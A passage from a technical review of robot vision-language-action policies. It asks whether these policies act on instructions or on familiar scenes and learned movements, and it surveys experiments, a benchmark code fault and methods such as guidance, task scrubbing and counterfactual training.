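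Other visual cues do override the instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two tasks from the Spatial suite, with a different camera angle for each, and then swapped the angles. π0 went for the wrong bowl in 99% of these trials and π0.5 in 100%. SmolVLA never followed the camera angle, but it completed the requested task in only 10% of trials. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced SmolVLA's backbone with PaliGemma, the one π0 uses, it became much more likely to follow the camera angle.

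Changing the camera angle alters the whole image, while a square occupies only one corner, which may explain why the camera angle came to determine the robot's behavior and the square didn't. The two experiments also differ in the policy and the number of tasks, so this is only a guess. Together, the experiments suggest that redundant instructions make a scene habit possible, and that the network and its earlier training influence whether it forms.

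### How far broader experience helps

The LIBERO policies learned only a few dozen tasks in nearly fixed scenes, but there is some evidence that wider experience weakens the habit. Gerigk and colleagues found that pretraining on robot actions made both SmolVLA and π0 more sensitive to language at the start of fine-tuning. In one of the real-robot tests by Fang and colleagues, π0.5 picked up a Rubik's Cube in 5 of 10 trials and a basketball in 6 of 10, although neither object had appeared in its fine-tuning data. It had evidently kept some ability from earlier training to act on words. But in four of the five failures with the cube, it reverted to the scene's trained task.

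A policy that relies on how a scene looks should also fail when the scene looks different. Lian and colleagues trained a vision-only policy on real robot recordings and tested it in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look unlike the recordings. Its success rate was close to 0%, while the same architecture trained with instructions reached 55.2%. On the RoboCasa kitchen tasks, where the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes, a vision-only policy had nearly matched one trained with instructions. A policy trained without language can thus do almost as well in familiar scenes and fail almost completely in unfamiliar ones. This doesn't establish that the policy trained with instructions would change tasks on request, because the four SimplerEnv tasks involve different objects, and the policy may be able to identify the task from those objects alone.

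More demonstrations and more varied layouts don't reliably produce that ability either. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, placed five household objects on a simulated table and asked the robot to grasp one of them. Every instruction requires the same skill, and the policy needs the words to know which object to choose. SmolVLA succeeded in 90% of trials when each object was confined to a 4 by 6 cm patch. When objects could be anywhere on the table, it succeeded in 2%, and increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations made no meaningful difference.

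Emukpere and colleagues argue that grasping holds up better than choosing the right object. The results only partly support this, since grasping also deteriorated badly. Under full randomisation, SmolVLA picked up something in 12 of 100 trials and held the named object at the end in 2 of those, about what choosing at random among five objects would give. π0.5 picked up something in 15 trials and ended with the named object in 6, so it may have been choosing better than chance, but there were very few grasps to judge from.

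In a second test, which isolates the choice of object more clearly, Emukpere and colleagues used the small patches again. They trained SmolVLA with each object in three of the five regions, then placed it in one of the other two. Success fell from 44% with familiar pairings of object and region to 0% with new ones. The gripper ended near the named object in every familiar-pairing trial but in only 2% of new-pairing trials, although it still picked up something in 31% of the new-pairing trials. The policy had learned to use the words, since only the instruction identified the object to fetch, but what it had learned depended on where each object had been during training.

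Policies with much broader training may behave differently. Gerigk and colleagues mention π0.7, a 2026 successor to π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, as a system that combines broader data with changes to the model and its training to improve generalization. The instruction swaps described above were run on smaller or earlier policies, mostly after narrow fine-tuning, so their success rates can't be assumed to hold for π0.7.

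### Making the words count for more

If a policy responds to the words but the scene outweighs them, one remedy is to amplify that response. Fang and colleagues do this with Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), which runs two policies side by side. One receives the observation and the instruction and proposes an action chunk a_cond. The other receives only the observation and proposes a_uncond. The robot then carries out

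a_CAG = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond)

The difference in brackets estimates what the words contributed to the action, and ω scales that contribution. At ω = 0 the robot acts on the scene alone, and at ω = 1 it behaves like the ordinary policy. Above 1, the words shift the action further in the same direction.

Suppose the trained object lies 10 cm to the left of the gripper and the named object 10 cm to the right. The scene-only policy proposes moving 10 cm left, while the full policy proposes 4 cm left. The words have shifted the movement 6 cm to the right, but not enough to reverse its direction. With ω = 1.5 the arm still moves 1 cm left. With ω = 3 it moves 8 cm right and nearly reaches the named object, but with ω = 4 it overshoots by 4 cm. If the words had made no difference, no value of ω would help. If they had pulled the arm towards a place where the object used to be, guidance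 would strengthen that pull too.

Fang and colleagues used ω = 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied more heavily on the scene. In the simplest version, the scene-only policy is the same network with its instruction removed. This version required no training and raised π0.5's contact with the named object on LIBERO-CF from 30.8% to 40.5%. Since no weights changed, the instruction must already have been shifting the actions in a useful direction, with the policy's reliance on the scene masking part of the effect.

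A separately trained vision-only policy made the guidance stronger:

| Policy | New task, without and with CAG | Original task, without and with CAG |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% → 2.1% | 78.6% → 41.0% |
| π0 | 9.6% → 10.4% | 45.0% → 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% → 21.7% | 60.9% → 36.2% |

For all three policies, guidance reduced the old behaviour much more than it increased the new behaviour. OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task 37.6 percentage points less often, but the requested task only 1.7 points more often. Weakening a scene habit evidently doesn't ensure that the robot follows the instruction. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the remaining gap may come from a lack of skill, which CAG cannot supply.

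On the real arm, where the alternatives were easier for the policy, CAG raised success by 17.2 percentage points on average and contact with the correct target by 9.4. Even so, when asked for the left cup, the robot went for the middle one in 7 of 10 trials.

Image generators that use a similar form of guidance often train a single network to work both with and without text by randomly dropping the text during training. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 this way, it touched the named object in 9.5% of CF-Spatial trials, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary policy without guidance. Training the policy to act without an instruction apparently strengthened its habit of doing what the scene suggests.

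Lian and colleagues change the training objective instead. Their method, LangForce, aims to increase the ratio between the probability of an action with the instruction and its probability from the scene alone. By Bayes' rule,

log [π(a | o, l) / p(a | o)] = log p(l | a, o) − log p(l | o)

The right-hand side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after seeing the action than from the scene alone. If a robot picks up the bowl whatever it is told, its action reveals nothing about the instruction and the difference is zero. The difference is large for an action that occurs only in response to one instruction.

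To estimate both sides, LangForce adds 64 learned tokens that carry information from the backbone to the action decoder. In this backbone, a token can attend only to what comes before it. Placing the new tokens before the instruction therefore gives a vision-only branch, and placing them after it gives the full policy. The total loss is

L = (1 − λ)·L_full + λ·L_vision − β·L_ratio

where L_full and L_vision are the usual flow-matching losses of the two branches, L_ratio is the term to increase, λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1. Only the full branch runs on the robot.

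The implementation departs from the theory in the ratio term, where features from the vision-only branch stand in for the action. These features are computed from the images, so they cannot contain any information about the instruction that is not already in the images. The gains are therefore better evidence that the whole method works than that it works for the stated reason. Success rose from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. The new tokens alone accounted for 2.3 points of the SimplerEnv gain.

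The more relevant test for instruction following used a real arm and four vegetables, with 100 demonstrations per vegetable in the same scene. Lian and colleagues report success in 97 of 120 trials with LangForce and 71 of 120 without it. This suggests that a policy can fail to fully use its instructions even when the training data require them, and that a different training objective can partly correct this. But the results don't show which vegetable the robot chose, only whether it succeeded, so better grasping may explain part of the difference.

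Another approach is to make the instruction less predictable from the scene. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this without new demonstrations. At points where a recorded robot could have done something else, a vision-language model proposes another instruction and a simple command that would begin to carry it out, such as "turn left". A separate policy trained on simple commands generates the movement. The training data then pairs the same image with several instructions and several actions.

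The reasoning again relies on the conditional mutual information I(a; l | o). If c is the simple command that corresponds to an action, then

I(a; l | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | l, o)

The right-hand side grows when many commands are possible in a scene and each instruction clearly implies one of them. Glossop and colleagues tried to meet both conditions, but human judges found only about 70% of the counterfactual labels accurate.

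Even with these noisy labels, a navigation policy followed instructions 27% better than one trained without them. For a robot arm, the labels roughly doubled the success rate when the scene contained distracting objects and made no clear difference when it didn't. This is consistent with the labels helping the policy use the words to choose, since there is little to choose between without distractors. The ordinary policy often wavered between plausible actions when distractors were present, so a fixed habit was not its only problem.

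It is unclear how well the data remedy scales for narrow fine-tuning. Hou and Zhao raised π0.5's success rate on one new task from 3.75% to 90% by training on demonstrations of it, a gain they attribute to memorisation. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new ones from 0% to 28%, but success on them reached only 4% when the mix included all 40 original tasks. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights on one graphics processor, so a larger training run might do better. Still, adding a few counterfactual tasks may not be enough when most of the data lets the robot infer the task from the scene.

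Task scrubbing, the method of Gerigk and colleagues, leaves the data alone and makes the visual cue harder to use. During training, an extra classifier tries to identify the task from the image features, while the visual part of the network learns to make the classifier fail. The combined loss is

L = L_action + w·L_task

where L_task is the classifier's error and w sets its weight. The classifier's weights change so as to reduce L_task. When the training signal reaches the visual pathway, its sign flips, so that pathway learns to increase L_task. Image features that reveal the task keep shifting during training, and the instruction becomes the steadier guide to the right action.

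In the test with swapped camera angles, scrubbing cut π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success from 0% to 48%. π0.5 improved in two of three training runs, but in the third it still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time. In real-robot trials where the cup colour and background conflicted with the instruction, a version of SmolVLA with an older backbone always followed the colour and background before scrubbing and always followed the instruction afterwards.

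After training, Gerigk and colleagues could still identify the task from the network's image features with a simple classifier. A policy can therefore recognise a scene's usual task without carrying it out, if training has made the words the easier cue to act on. They tested this only with pairs of tasks, and chose w partly by its effect on success when the cues conflicted. Choosing w would be harder for someone who doesn't know in advance which cue will mislead the robot.

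## When words do steer the arm, do they name a goal or recall a learned movement?

Even when a policy acts on its instruction rather than the look of the scene, the arm may go to the wrong place. Given "pick up the soup", the policy might find the soup in the camera image, or it might repeat the movement that went with those words in training. It responds to language in both cases, but in the second it uses the instruction to choose a learned movement rather than as a description of a target.

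Zhou and colleagues saw signs of recall in their LIBERO-PRO tests. When they replaced, moved or removed the target object, or garbled the instruction, the arm followed nearly the same path. We can't tell from the path alone whether the scene or the words triggered it, or whether the policy can still correct it using vision.

### Two policies that fit the same demonstrations

Chen and colleagues compare two idealised policies. One is the lookup, which acts on k(l), the training instruction closest to the current one. The other is a grounded policy, which works out what the instruction refers to, r(l), and locates it in the current observation with a function g:

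π_ground(a | o, l) = π(a | g(o, r(l)))

If someone moves the soup, g returns a new location and the action changes. The sentence hasn't changed, so k(l) stays the same and the lookup produces the old movement.

Demonstrations can distinguish these policies only if the same sentence sometimes requires a different movement, which hardly ever happens in LIBERO. Chen and colleagues measured how far the objects and fixtures in a standard test layout are from their positions in the nearest demonstration of the same task. In 90% of layouts, the average distance was at most 0.3 cm in the Object suite and 1.7 cm in the Long suite, so a movement that worked in training will work again with small corrections.

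The flow-matching loss can't separate the two policies either. If the closest training instruction nearly fixes the demonstrated movement, the best prediction hardly changes when k(l) replaces both the observation and the instruction:

E[a − ε | x, τ, o, l] ≈ E[a − ε | x, τ, k(l)]

A network that relies on k(l) therefore gets almost the same loss as one that locates the object. More demonstrations of the same kind don't change this. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original data for the same number of steps. In every suite, its success rate with moved objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below its success rate on the standard tasks.

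This argument shows only that training could produce a lookup. But a policy that relied on one would make particular errors. When an object moves, the arm should return to the old spot. When the instruction changes, the closest training instruction may still be the original one, or it may belong to a third task. In that last case, the robot would competently perform a task that is neither the original nor the requested one, which would be hard to explain if the policy simply ignored language.

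### A fault in the benchmark's code

Before testing these predictions, Chen and colleagues had to repair LIBERO-PRO. For tests that reword the instruction or change the task, the benchmark writes the new instruction into a task file, but its released evaluation code reads the instruction from the file's name, which still has the original wording. A policy might therefore receive "put the bowl on the cabinet" while the simulator checks for the plate, so a policy that followed the instruction perfectly would score zero. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the problem, and Chen and colleagues applied the fix recommended in the project's repository. As a check, they wrote a program that reads the target from the delivered instruction and knows where every object is. It completed 90 of 100 trials with changed tasks in the Object suite, so the tasks are feasible.

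The fault affects any published score for changed tasks or reworded instructions that was produced with the released code without the fix. A policy that follows instructions would score too low on changed tasks. Scores for reworded instructions would not measure the effect of rewording, because the policy never received the new words. Tests that move or recolour objects keep the original instruction, so they are unaffected. Three measurements of π0.5 on Goal with altered positions roughly agree: 38% from Zhou and colleagues, 34.2% from Chen and colleagues, and 33.2% from *Seeing Is Not Reaching*.

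It isn't always clear which published scores came from the unrepaired code. For example, Xu and colleagues reported 1% for π0.5 on Object with a changed target, while Chen and colleagues measured 11.0% and *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports 10.6%. Faulty delivery could explain the gap, but so could a different version of the policy. Either way, the 1% is a poor baseline for judging BayesVLA's 10%.

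With the correct instructions, the overall pattern survives:

| Suite | π0.5: standard | π0.5: Position | π0.5: Task | GR00T N1.7: standard | GR00T N1.7: Position | GR00T N1.7: Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 46.6% | 53.0% | 93.6% | 1.2% | 51.4% |
| Object | 98.6% | 18.2% | 11.0% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 34.2% | 21.2% | 94.2% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Long | 91.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% | 89.0% | 0.2% | 10.2% |

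Rewording still did little harm. π0.5 succeeded in 90.8% to 99.0% of those trials, depending on the suite.

### What the arm does instead

To find out what the failures consist of, Chen and colleagues ran 381 further trials of π0.5 with altered instructions or scenes. An annotator compared each video with the original task, the requested change and the other training tasks:

| Suite | Trials | Original task | Another training task | Mixture of familiar tasks | Requested change, at least roughly | No coherent movement |
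|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 120 | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| Object | 69 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Goal | 120 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Long | 72 | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| All | 381 | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 |

The robot followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of the trials and made no coherent movement in only 4%. The familiar share rises to 87% of 291 trials when we exclude those where the change was mild enough for the familiar behaviour to remain valid. A second annotator labelled 117 of the videos and agreed in 91% of cases on whether the behaviour was familiar. GR00T N1.7 followed a familiar behaviour in 73% of trials and made no coherent movement in 13%.

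When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of a Goal suite instruction at once, π0.5 carried out a different training task in 21 of 30 trials. We would expect this error if the policy used the instruction to look up a learned movement, but not if it ignored language. When they changed only the verb, π0.5 stayed with the original task in 27 of 33 trials. All ten Goal tasks share a scene, so even staying with the original task usually depends on the words. The altered instruction is still similar enough to the original to trigger the same movement.

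In the Spatial suite, when the instruction named a new destination, the robot still went to the original one in all 30 trials. So π0.5 probably also took the objects to the familiar place in most of Hou and Zhao's trials with changed destinations, all of which it failed.

Chen and colleagues then tested choosing an object separately from tracking it, using the Object suite and leaving the instruction unchanged. When they shifted the target by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 trials. When they swapped the target with another object, the arm went for the object now in the target's place in 25 of 30 trials. Finally, they swapped the objects and also shifted the wrong one 10 cm from the target's old place. In all nine trials, the arm followed the wrong object to its shifted position and picked it up.

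Nine trials is a small sample, but they rule out simple replay of stored coordinates in those cases. They also show that accurate hand-eye coordination is poor evidence that a robot has understood its instruction. It's less clear whether the policy chose the wrong object or went to a familiar area and grasped whatever was there.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* offers some support for this second reading. In one test, the researchers placed ten objects at various distances from their training positions. π0.5 closed its gripper on the named object in 179 of 200 trials when the object was less than 20 cm from its training position, in 16 of 143 at 20 to 30 cm, and in none of 246 beyond that. Action tokens' attention to an object also weakens as the gripper gets further from it. Vision may therefore correct the last part of a movement without determining where the movement goes.

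### The internal state behind the choice

If an altered instruction makes the policy recall another task, the network's internal state should resemble the state for that task. Chen and colleagues examined 45 Goal trials in which π0.5 had carried out the wrong training task. They compared the stored representation of scene and instruction, which the action tokens attend to, with the representation that each of the ten training instructions produces in the same scene. In 34 of the 45 trials, the closest match was the representation for the task the robot performed. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 trials, so the match involves more than shared words.

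They also replaced the stored representation while the robot was moving. They used 50 pairs of Object tasks in which the second task's target was also present in the first task's scene, and ran each pair four times. The robot was given the first task's scene and instruction, but at every step the action tokens read a representation computed from the second task's opening image and instruction. π0.5 ended nearer the second task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 control trials that kept the original representation. GR00T N1.7 did so in 121 of 200. Both policies completed the first task in every control trial, but neither completed it after the replacement.

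This shows that the representation strongly influences where the arm goes, but not that the words in it were responsible, because it also contained a picture of another scene. That picture never updated, which helps explain why no robot completed the second task either. In a narrower test on the 45 Goal cases, Chen and colleagues kept the image and substituted only the representation of a different instruction, for a single prediction. The predicted movement shifted towards the demonstrations of the substituted task, with a cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.18 for the other tasks (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation).

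### Where six policies go when the words and the scene disagree

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* compares six policies on five Object scenes to separate the scene shortcut from the instruction shortcut. The six policies include TurboVLA, a small policy designed for speed, and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates its actions one token at a time, along with familiar ones. The researchers recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the arm was heading even if the grasp failed.

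When the researchers swapped the target with another object and kept the instruction the same, five of the six policies closed the gripper at the target's old place in 796 of 800 trials. π0.5 did so in 121 of 200 and found the target in its new place in 42. They then left each scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. They chose scenes where the two shortcuts and correct grounding would each lead to a different place.

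| Policy | Trials | Place of the scene's usual target | Named object's training place | Named object itself | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly acted on the scene rather than the instruction. The three π policies mostly followed the instruction, but went to where the named object used to be. Only π0.5 went to the object itself, and it did so twice.

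These shortcuts could easily have been confused in other experiments. Every task in the Object suite has its target at one of just two positions, so the named object's position in training is often also where the scene's usual target sits. The words may therefore have caused some of the failures that Fang and colleagues attribute to the scene. This would help explain why π0 did so poorly without an instruction, yet often completed a scene's original task when given a different instruction. It may also explain some of the trials in which Xie and Alanwar swapped the instruction and π0.5 completed neither the old task nor the new one.

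A policy can also appear to follow an instruction when the words only trigger a learned movement. On LIBERO-PRO's changed Object tasks, π0 succeeded in 94% of trials on one task, picking up the alphabet soup, and 0% on the other nine, for an average of 9.4%. The soup in that scene is probably where it was during training.

### Two routes from the words to the arm

π0.5 presents a puzzle. When an object moves, the attention of the word tokens that name it moves along to its new position in the image. Averaged over nine moved objects, this attention was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5, compared with 0.8 times in π0 and 1.2 times in π0-FAST. Yet the arm still usually went to the old place. The network might not use what it has located, or something else might override it.

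*Seeing Is Not Reaching* tests these explanations by cutting connections inside the network. An instruction can reach π0.5's action tokens by two routes. On the image-mediated route, image tokens attend to the words, and the action tokens then attend to those image tokens. For example, the image token for the patch that shows the soup can carry information about the word "soup". On the direct route, the action tokens attend to the word tokens themselves. The researchers blocked either route by setting the relevant attention to zero in every layer, leaving the images and the instruction unchanged.

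If π0.5 makes no use of the located object, blocking the image-mediated route should change nothing. If the direct route overrides it, blocking that route should send the arm to the moved object more often. Each condition had 200 trials with a relocated target:

| Blocked route | Reached the moved object | Closed at the training place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
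| Image-mediated | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The count of reaches excludes grasps in two of the five tasks, because the moved object stood at a place used in training for another task and recall could also have led the arm there. The robot could therefore complete more tasks than it had counted reaches.

So π0.5 does use the object's location in the image, and the direct route works against this. In the original scenes, the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. In a longer run, it reached the object in 213 of 250 trials with only the image-mediated route blocked. As long as the soup stays where it was in training, either route takes the arm there, so success on the standard tasks can't show which one the policy relies on.

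The researchers also gave the two routes different instructions. In the soup task, with the normal instruction on the direct route to the action tokens, the arm closed at the soup's old place in 29 of 50 trials and found the soup in 21. With another object's instruction on that route, it closed at the old place in 9 and found the soup in 41. In the orange juice task, another object's instruction on the direct route sent the arm to the other object's training place in 16 of 50 trials. The arm never went there when the direct route carried the juice instruction or nothing, so in these cases the words themselves sent the arm to a place learned in training.

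The roles of the two routes are not cleanly separated, however. With both routes blocked, no instruction could influence π0.5's movement, yet it still closed its gripper at the training place in 86 of 200 trials, so the scene must partly draw it there. In π0, blocking the direct route changed almost nothing, and 198 of 200 closes were at the training place. Blocking the image-mediated route had about the same effect as blocking both, and shifted many closes to the suite's other target position. π0's recall from words therefore seems to run through its image tokens. Whether the image-mediated route grounds the instruction in the scene or recalls a learned movement depends on training.

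That difference arose before the policies were fine-tuned on LIBERO. PaliGemma, the backbone of all three π policies, directs attention from an object's name to the moved object. The pretrained π0.5 keeps this ability, but the pretrained π0 and π0-FAST have largely lost it. This may be because π0.5 was pretrained on more web data and on data from a wider variety of robots, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. They do suggest that narrow fine-tuning can leave a policy's grounding intact and add a competing habit.

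### Adding the movements that training left out

If instructions call up fixed movements because the data never required anything else, then demonstrations that require something else should weaken the link. Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), the method of Chen and colleagues, tests this. It pairs a demonstration (o, l, a) with another, (o′, l, a′), which has the same instruction but a different layout that requires a different movement. In LIBERO, they made the second one by mirroring or shifting the scene, transforming the recorded path to match and replaying it in the simulator. They kept only replays that completed the task. Training then minimises the usual imitation loss on both members of a pair in the same update:

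L_ECT = average of [L(o, l, a) + L(o′, l, a′)]

The clearest test used a real UR5e arm, with four objects and a box on a table. All policies started from the same version of π0.5 and learned from 400 demonstrations. The standard data had 100 demonstrations per object in one layout, while the ECT data had 25 per object in each of four layouts. Chen and colleagues then moved the objects and the box to positions not used in any training layout. The standard policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. Training on the varied data alone raised this to 30, and the full method with paired updates reached 35. The standard policy had succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with a reworded instruction, so handling new wording did not show that it could find a moved object.

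Most of the gain in LIBERO also came from the data. With the language model frozen, average success with altered positions rose from 36% to 56%, and paired updates added about 3 points. The full method raised success with changed tasks only from 21% to 28%.

Before ECT, π0.5 completed the original placement in 29 of 30 Spatial trials that specified a new destination; afterwards, it did so in 3. But it still picked up the bowl when the instruction named a different object. The added data paired the same destination words with different locations, while every Spatial instruction still named the black bowl, so nothing in that suite taught the policy to use the object word.

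An early version for the Object suite mirrored scenes from front to back. This changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the *standard* tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The instruction was no longer enough to determine the movement, and the image didn't clearly show which one was needed. Mirroring from left to right, or adding a shift, restored performance on the standard tasks.

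Chen and colleagues trained a standard policy further with reinforcement learning on the original LIBERO tasks, but this did not make up for the missing data. Its success rate with altered positions and changed tasks stayed within 4 points of its earlier level in every suite. This makes sense because a policy that recalls a learned movement also earns the reward when the objects are in their usual places. They ran this stage only once per policy and fairly briefly, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from longer training or more varied scenes.

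There is also evidence that varied positions aren't always enough. When Emukpere and colleagues trained SmolVLA with objects anywhere on the table, it almost never fetched the right one, even though the same instruction required different movements during training. The policy also has to learn how the words relate to the image, which may be easier from four distinct layouts, or for a policy such as π0.5 that already has some grounding. Chen and colleagues tested ECT only after task-specific fine-tuning, so its value for a broadly trained policy without that fine-tuning is unknown.

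### Strengthening one effect of the words and removing the other

The results with blocked routes suggest another test, which needs no training. Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), from *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, estimates what each route contributes to a movement and adjusts the two contributions separately. Let v be the direction that π0.5 predicts at one step of turning noise into actions. The policy makes the same prediction with each route blocked, and subtraction gives the two effects:

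v_ground = v − v(main-camera image tokens cannot attend to object names)

v_direct = v − v(action tokens cannot attend to the instruction)

The robot then follows

v_PSG = v + α·v_ground − β·v_direct

with α = 5 and β = 1. The researchers supply no object positions, and the weights of the network stay the same.

On the Object suite with altered positions, PSG raised the share of trials in which π0.5 reached the moved object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the standard tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers had chosen α and β partly using these tasks. On trials that shared no task or starting state with those used for that choice, success still rose from 13.9% to 28.2%.

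Because PSG adds no skill, π0.5 must already have been able to fetch many of the objects it was failing to fetch. With PSG, it reached the milk in 46 of 50 trials, up from 0. Such failures meet the capability condition in Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. Whether "go to where the milk was" counts as a goal still depends on which goals one is willing to consider.

Other failures look like missing grounding. The name "BBQ sauce" drew no particular attention to the sauce in the image, and PSG produced no reaches to it in the altered scene. With π0, PSG produced 6 reaches in 500 trials. An arm can therefore go to the old place for different reasons in different policies, or for different objects within one policy.

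Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG) amplifies the instruction's whole effect, so it can't adjust the two parts separately. Suppose the soup has moved to the right, and butter is now in its old place on the left. Without an instruction, the arm would go straight ahead. The instruction's image-mediated (grounding) effect shifts the movement 3 cm right and its direct effect shifts it 5 cm left, so the arm goes 2 cm left. CAG with ω = 1.5 scales the whole shift to 3 cm left, closer to the butter. Removing the direct effect gives 3 cm right, and then adding the grounding effect once more gives 6 cm right. In a real network, the effects may not simply add.

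In the actual soup test, CAG reduced reaches to the soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the grasps were of the butter. PSG increased reaches to the soup to 42. CAG did help with the orange juice, and it can work well when the scene is the main influence competing with the instruction. In the Spatial part of LIBERO-CF, where the scene stays familiar and the instruction changes, CAG raised reaches to the named object from 30.3% to 41.9%, slightly more than PSG, which raised them to 38.8%.

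## Is the requested object represented inside the policy when the arm goes elsewhere?

When an arm reaches for the wrong object, the request may have been lost between the language input and the motor commands, or the network may still represent the request but base its action on something else. Jiang and colleagues looked for a representation of the request inside policies that were failing to carry it out.

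They used the ten scenes of LIBERO's Object suite. Each contains its usual target and five other objects, all of which also appear in the training data. Jiang and colleagues asked for the other objects in turn and changed nothing else. They did the same on real robots in six scenes. They recorded which object the arm made a committed attempt to reach or grasp, and whether it completed the task with that object:

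| Policy | Setting | Went for original object | Went for requested object | Completed original task | Completed requested task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO Object | 86.5% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO Object | 96.5% | 1.3% | 90.9% | 0.5% |
| FastWAM | LIBERO Object | 98.3% | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA | LIBERO Object | 96.3% | 1.8% | 84.4% | 1.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 80.8% | 10.8% | 74.2% | 5.8% |
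| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 94.2% | 4.2% | 90.8% | 3.3% |

FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn from video prediction, followed the new request no better than the two VLA policies. All four mostly did the scene's usual task, and did it competently.

### Two different accounts of π0.5

For π0.5, this result is hard to reconcile with *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. When the researchers in that study asked for a different object in an unchanged Object scene, the arm went to that object's training location in 157 of 200 trials and to the scene's usual target in 36.

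The choice of scenes could explain part of the gap. The Object suite has only two target positions, so the requested object's old place is often also the place of the scene's usual target. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* avoided this overlap in its trials. Where it occurs, Jiang and colleagues would count an arm that went to the requested object's old place from memory as going for the usual target.

However, the two places would have to coincide in about 87% of the pairs to produce the overall rate of 86.5%, assuming π0.5 went to the usual target in 18% of trials when the places differ and in about 97% when they coincide, as the counts in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* suggest. If the ten training targets were split evenly between the two positions, we would expect the places to coincide in fewer than half of the pairs. An arm that recalled old places should also have gone fairly often to some third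 object, but π0.5 went to either the requested or the original object in 99.5% of its trials.

A loose definition of "went for" can't explain the difference either, because the robot finished the original task in 69.5% of trials. The most likely explanation is that the studies used different weights. Jiang and colleagues used a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on the full LIBERO benchmark, either a public one or, where none existed, their own. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* may have tested a different version. Xie and Alanwar's instruction swaps in the same suite gave a third pattern, in which π0.5 often completed neither task. Only a test of one set of weights on both sets of trials would confirm that the weights explain the difference. For now, it seems unsafe to say that π0.5 in general follows the scene, or that it follows the words to an old location.

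### Reading the request with a linear probe

To test whether the request survives inside the network, Jiang and colleagues used linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity while the network itself stays frozen. They ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on all 60 combinations of scene and requested object (36 for the real robot), took the vectors for the instruction tokens at a given layer, and averaged them into a single vector h. The probe computes a score for each possible object,

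scores = Wh + b

and its guess is the object with the highest score. Training chooses W and b to bring the scores close to 1 for the right object and 0 for the others, with a penalty on large values in W. A second probe did the same for the identity of the scene.

On combinations held out from training, the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after the policies were fine-tuned. They identified the scene nearly as well.

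The result for the object is not very surprising, because the probe works on the tokens of the sentence that names it. "Milk" and "ketchup" enter the network as different vectors, so the probe would succeed even if the network only carried that difference from layer to layer. The result rules out the explanation that the arm fails because the network erases the name, but it doesn't show that the network has connected the name with the object in the image.

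The result for the scene is more informative because the instruction contains no information about the scene, so that information must have come from the images through attention. In the real-robot set, all six scenes had the same six requests, so the object's name couldn't have identified the scene.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar gap between what a probe can recover and what the robot does. Probes on the late layers of each language-capable policy classified the type of prompt, such as normal or negated, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when π0.5 was told *not* to do a task, it did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

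### Does the request reach the actions?

A name could survive in the instruction tokens without ever affecting the part of the network that produces movement. Jiang and colleagues examined this with what they call a layerwise action lens. They recorded one successful run per policy on an Object task. At each point where the policy had planned a new chunk of actions, they reran the planning with a different instruction, keeping the images, the robot's state and the random starting noise the same. At every layer, they passed the action tokens through the network's own final output step, as if that layer were the last. This gives an early estimate â of the action, which they compared with the estimate under the original instruction:

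D = ‖â_new − â_original‖² / d

where d is the number of values in the action. If the instruction had no effect on the action tokens, D would be zero. In all four policies it was above zero. Naming an object absent from the scene produced the smallest differences, naming another visible object produced larger ones, and an unrelated sentence produced the largest.

So the changed request alters the computation of the action. But D measures only the size of the shift, not its direction. A 3 cm shift towards the milk gives the same value as a 3 cm shift away from it, and the robot may pick up the original object in both cases. The estimates from early layers are also rough, since the output step was trained to work on the last layer. With one run per policy, always on the way to the original object, we can't tell how general the pattern is.

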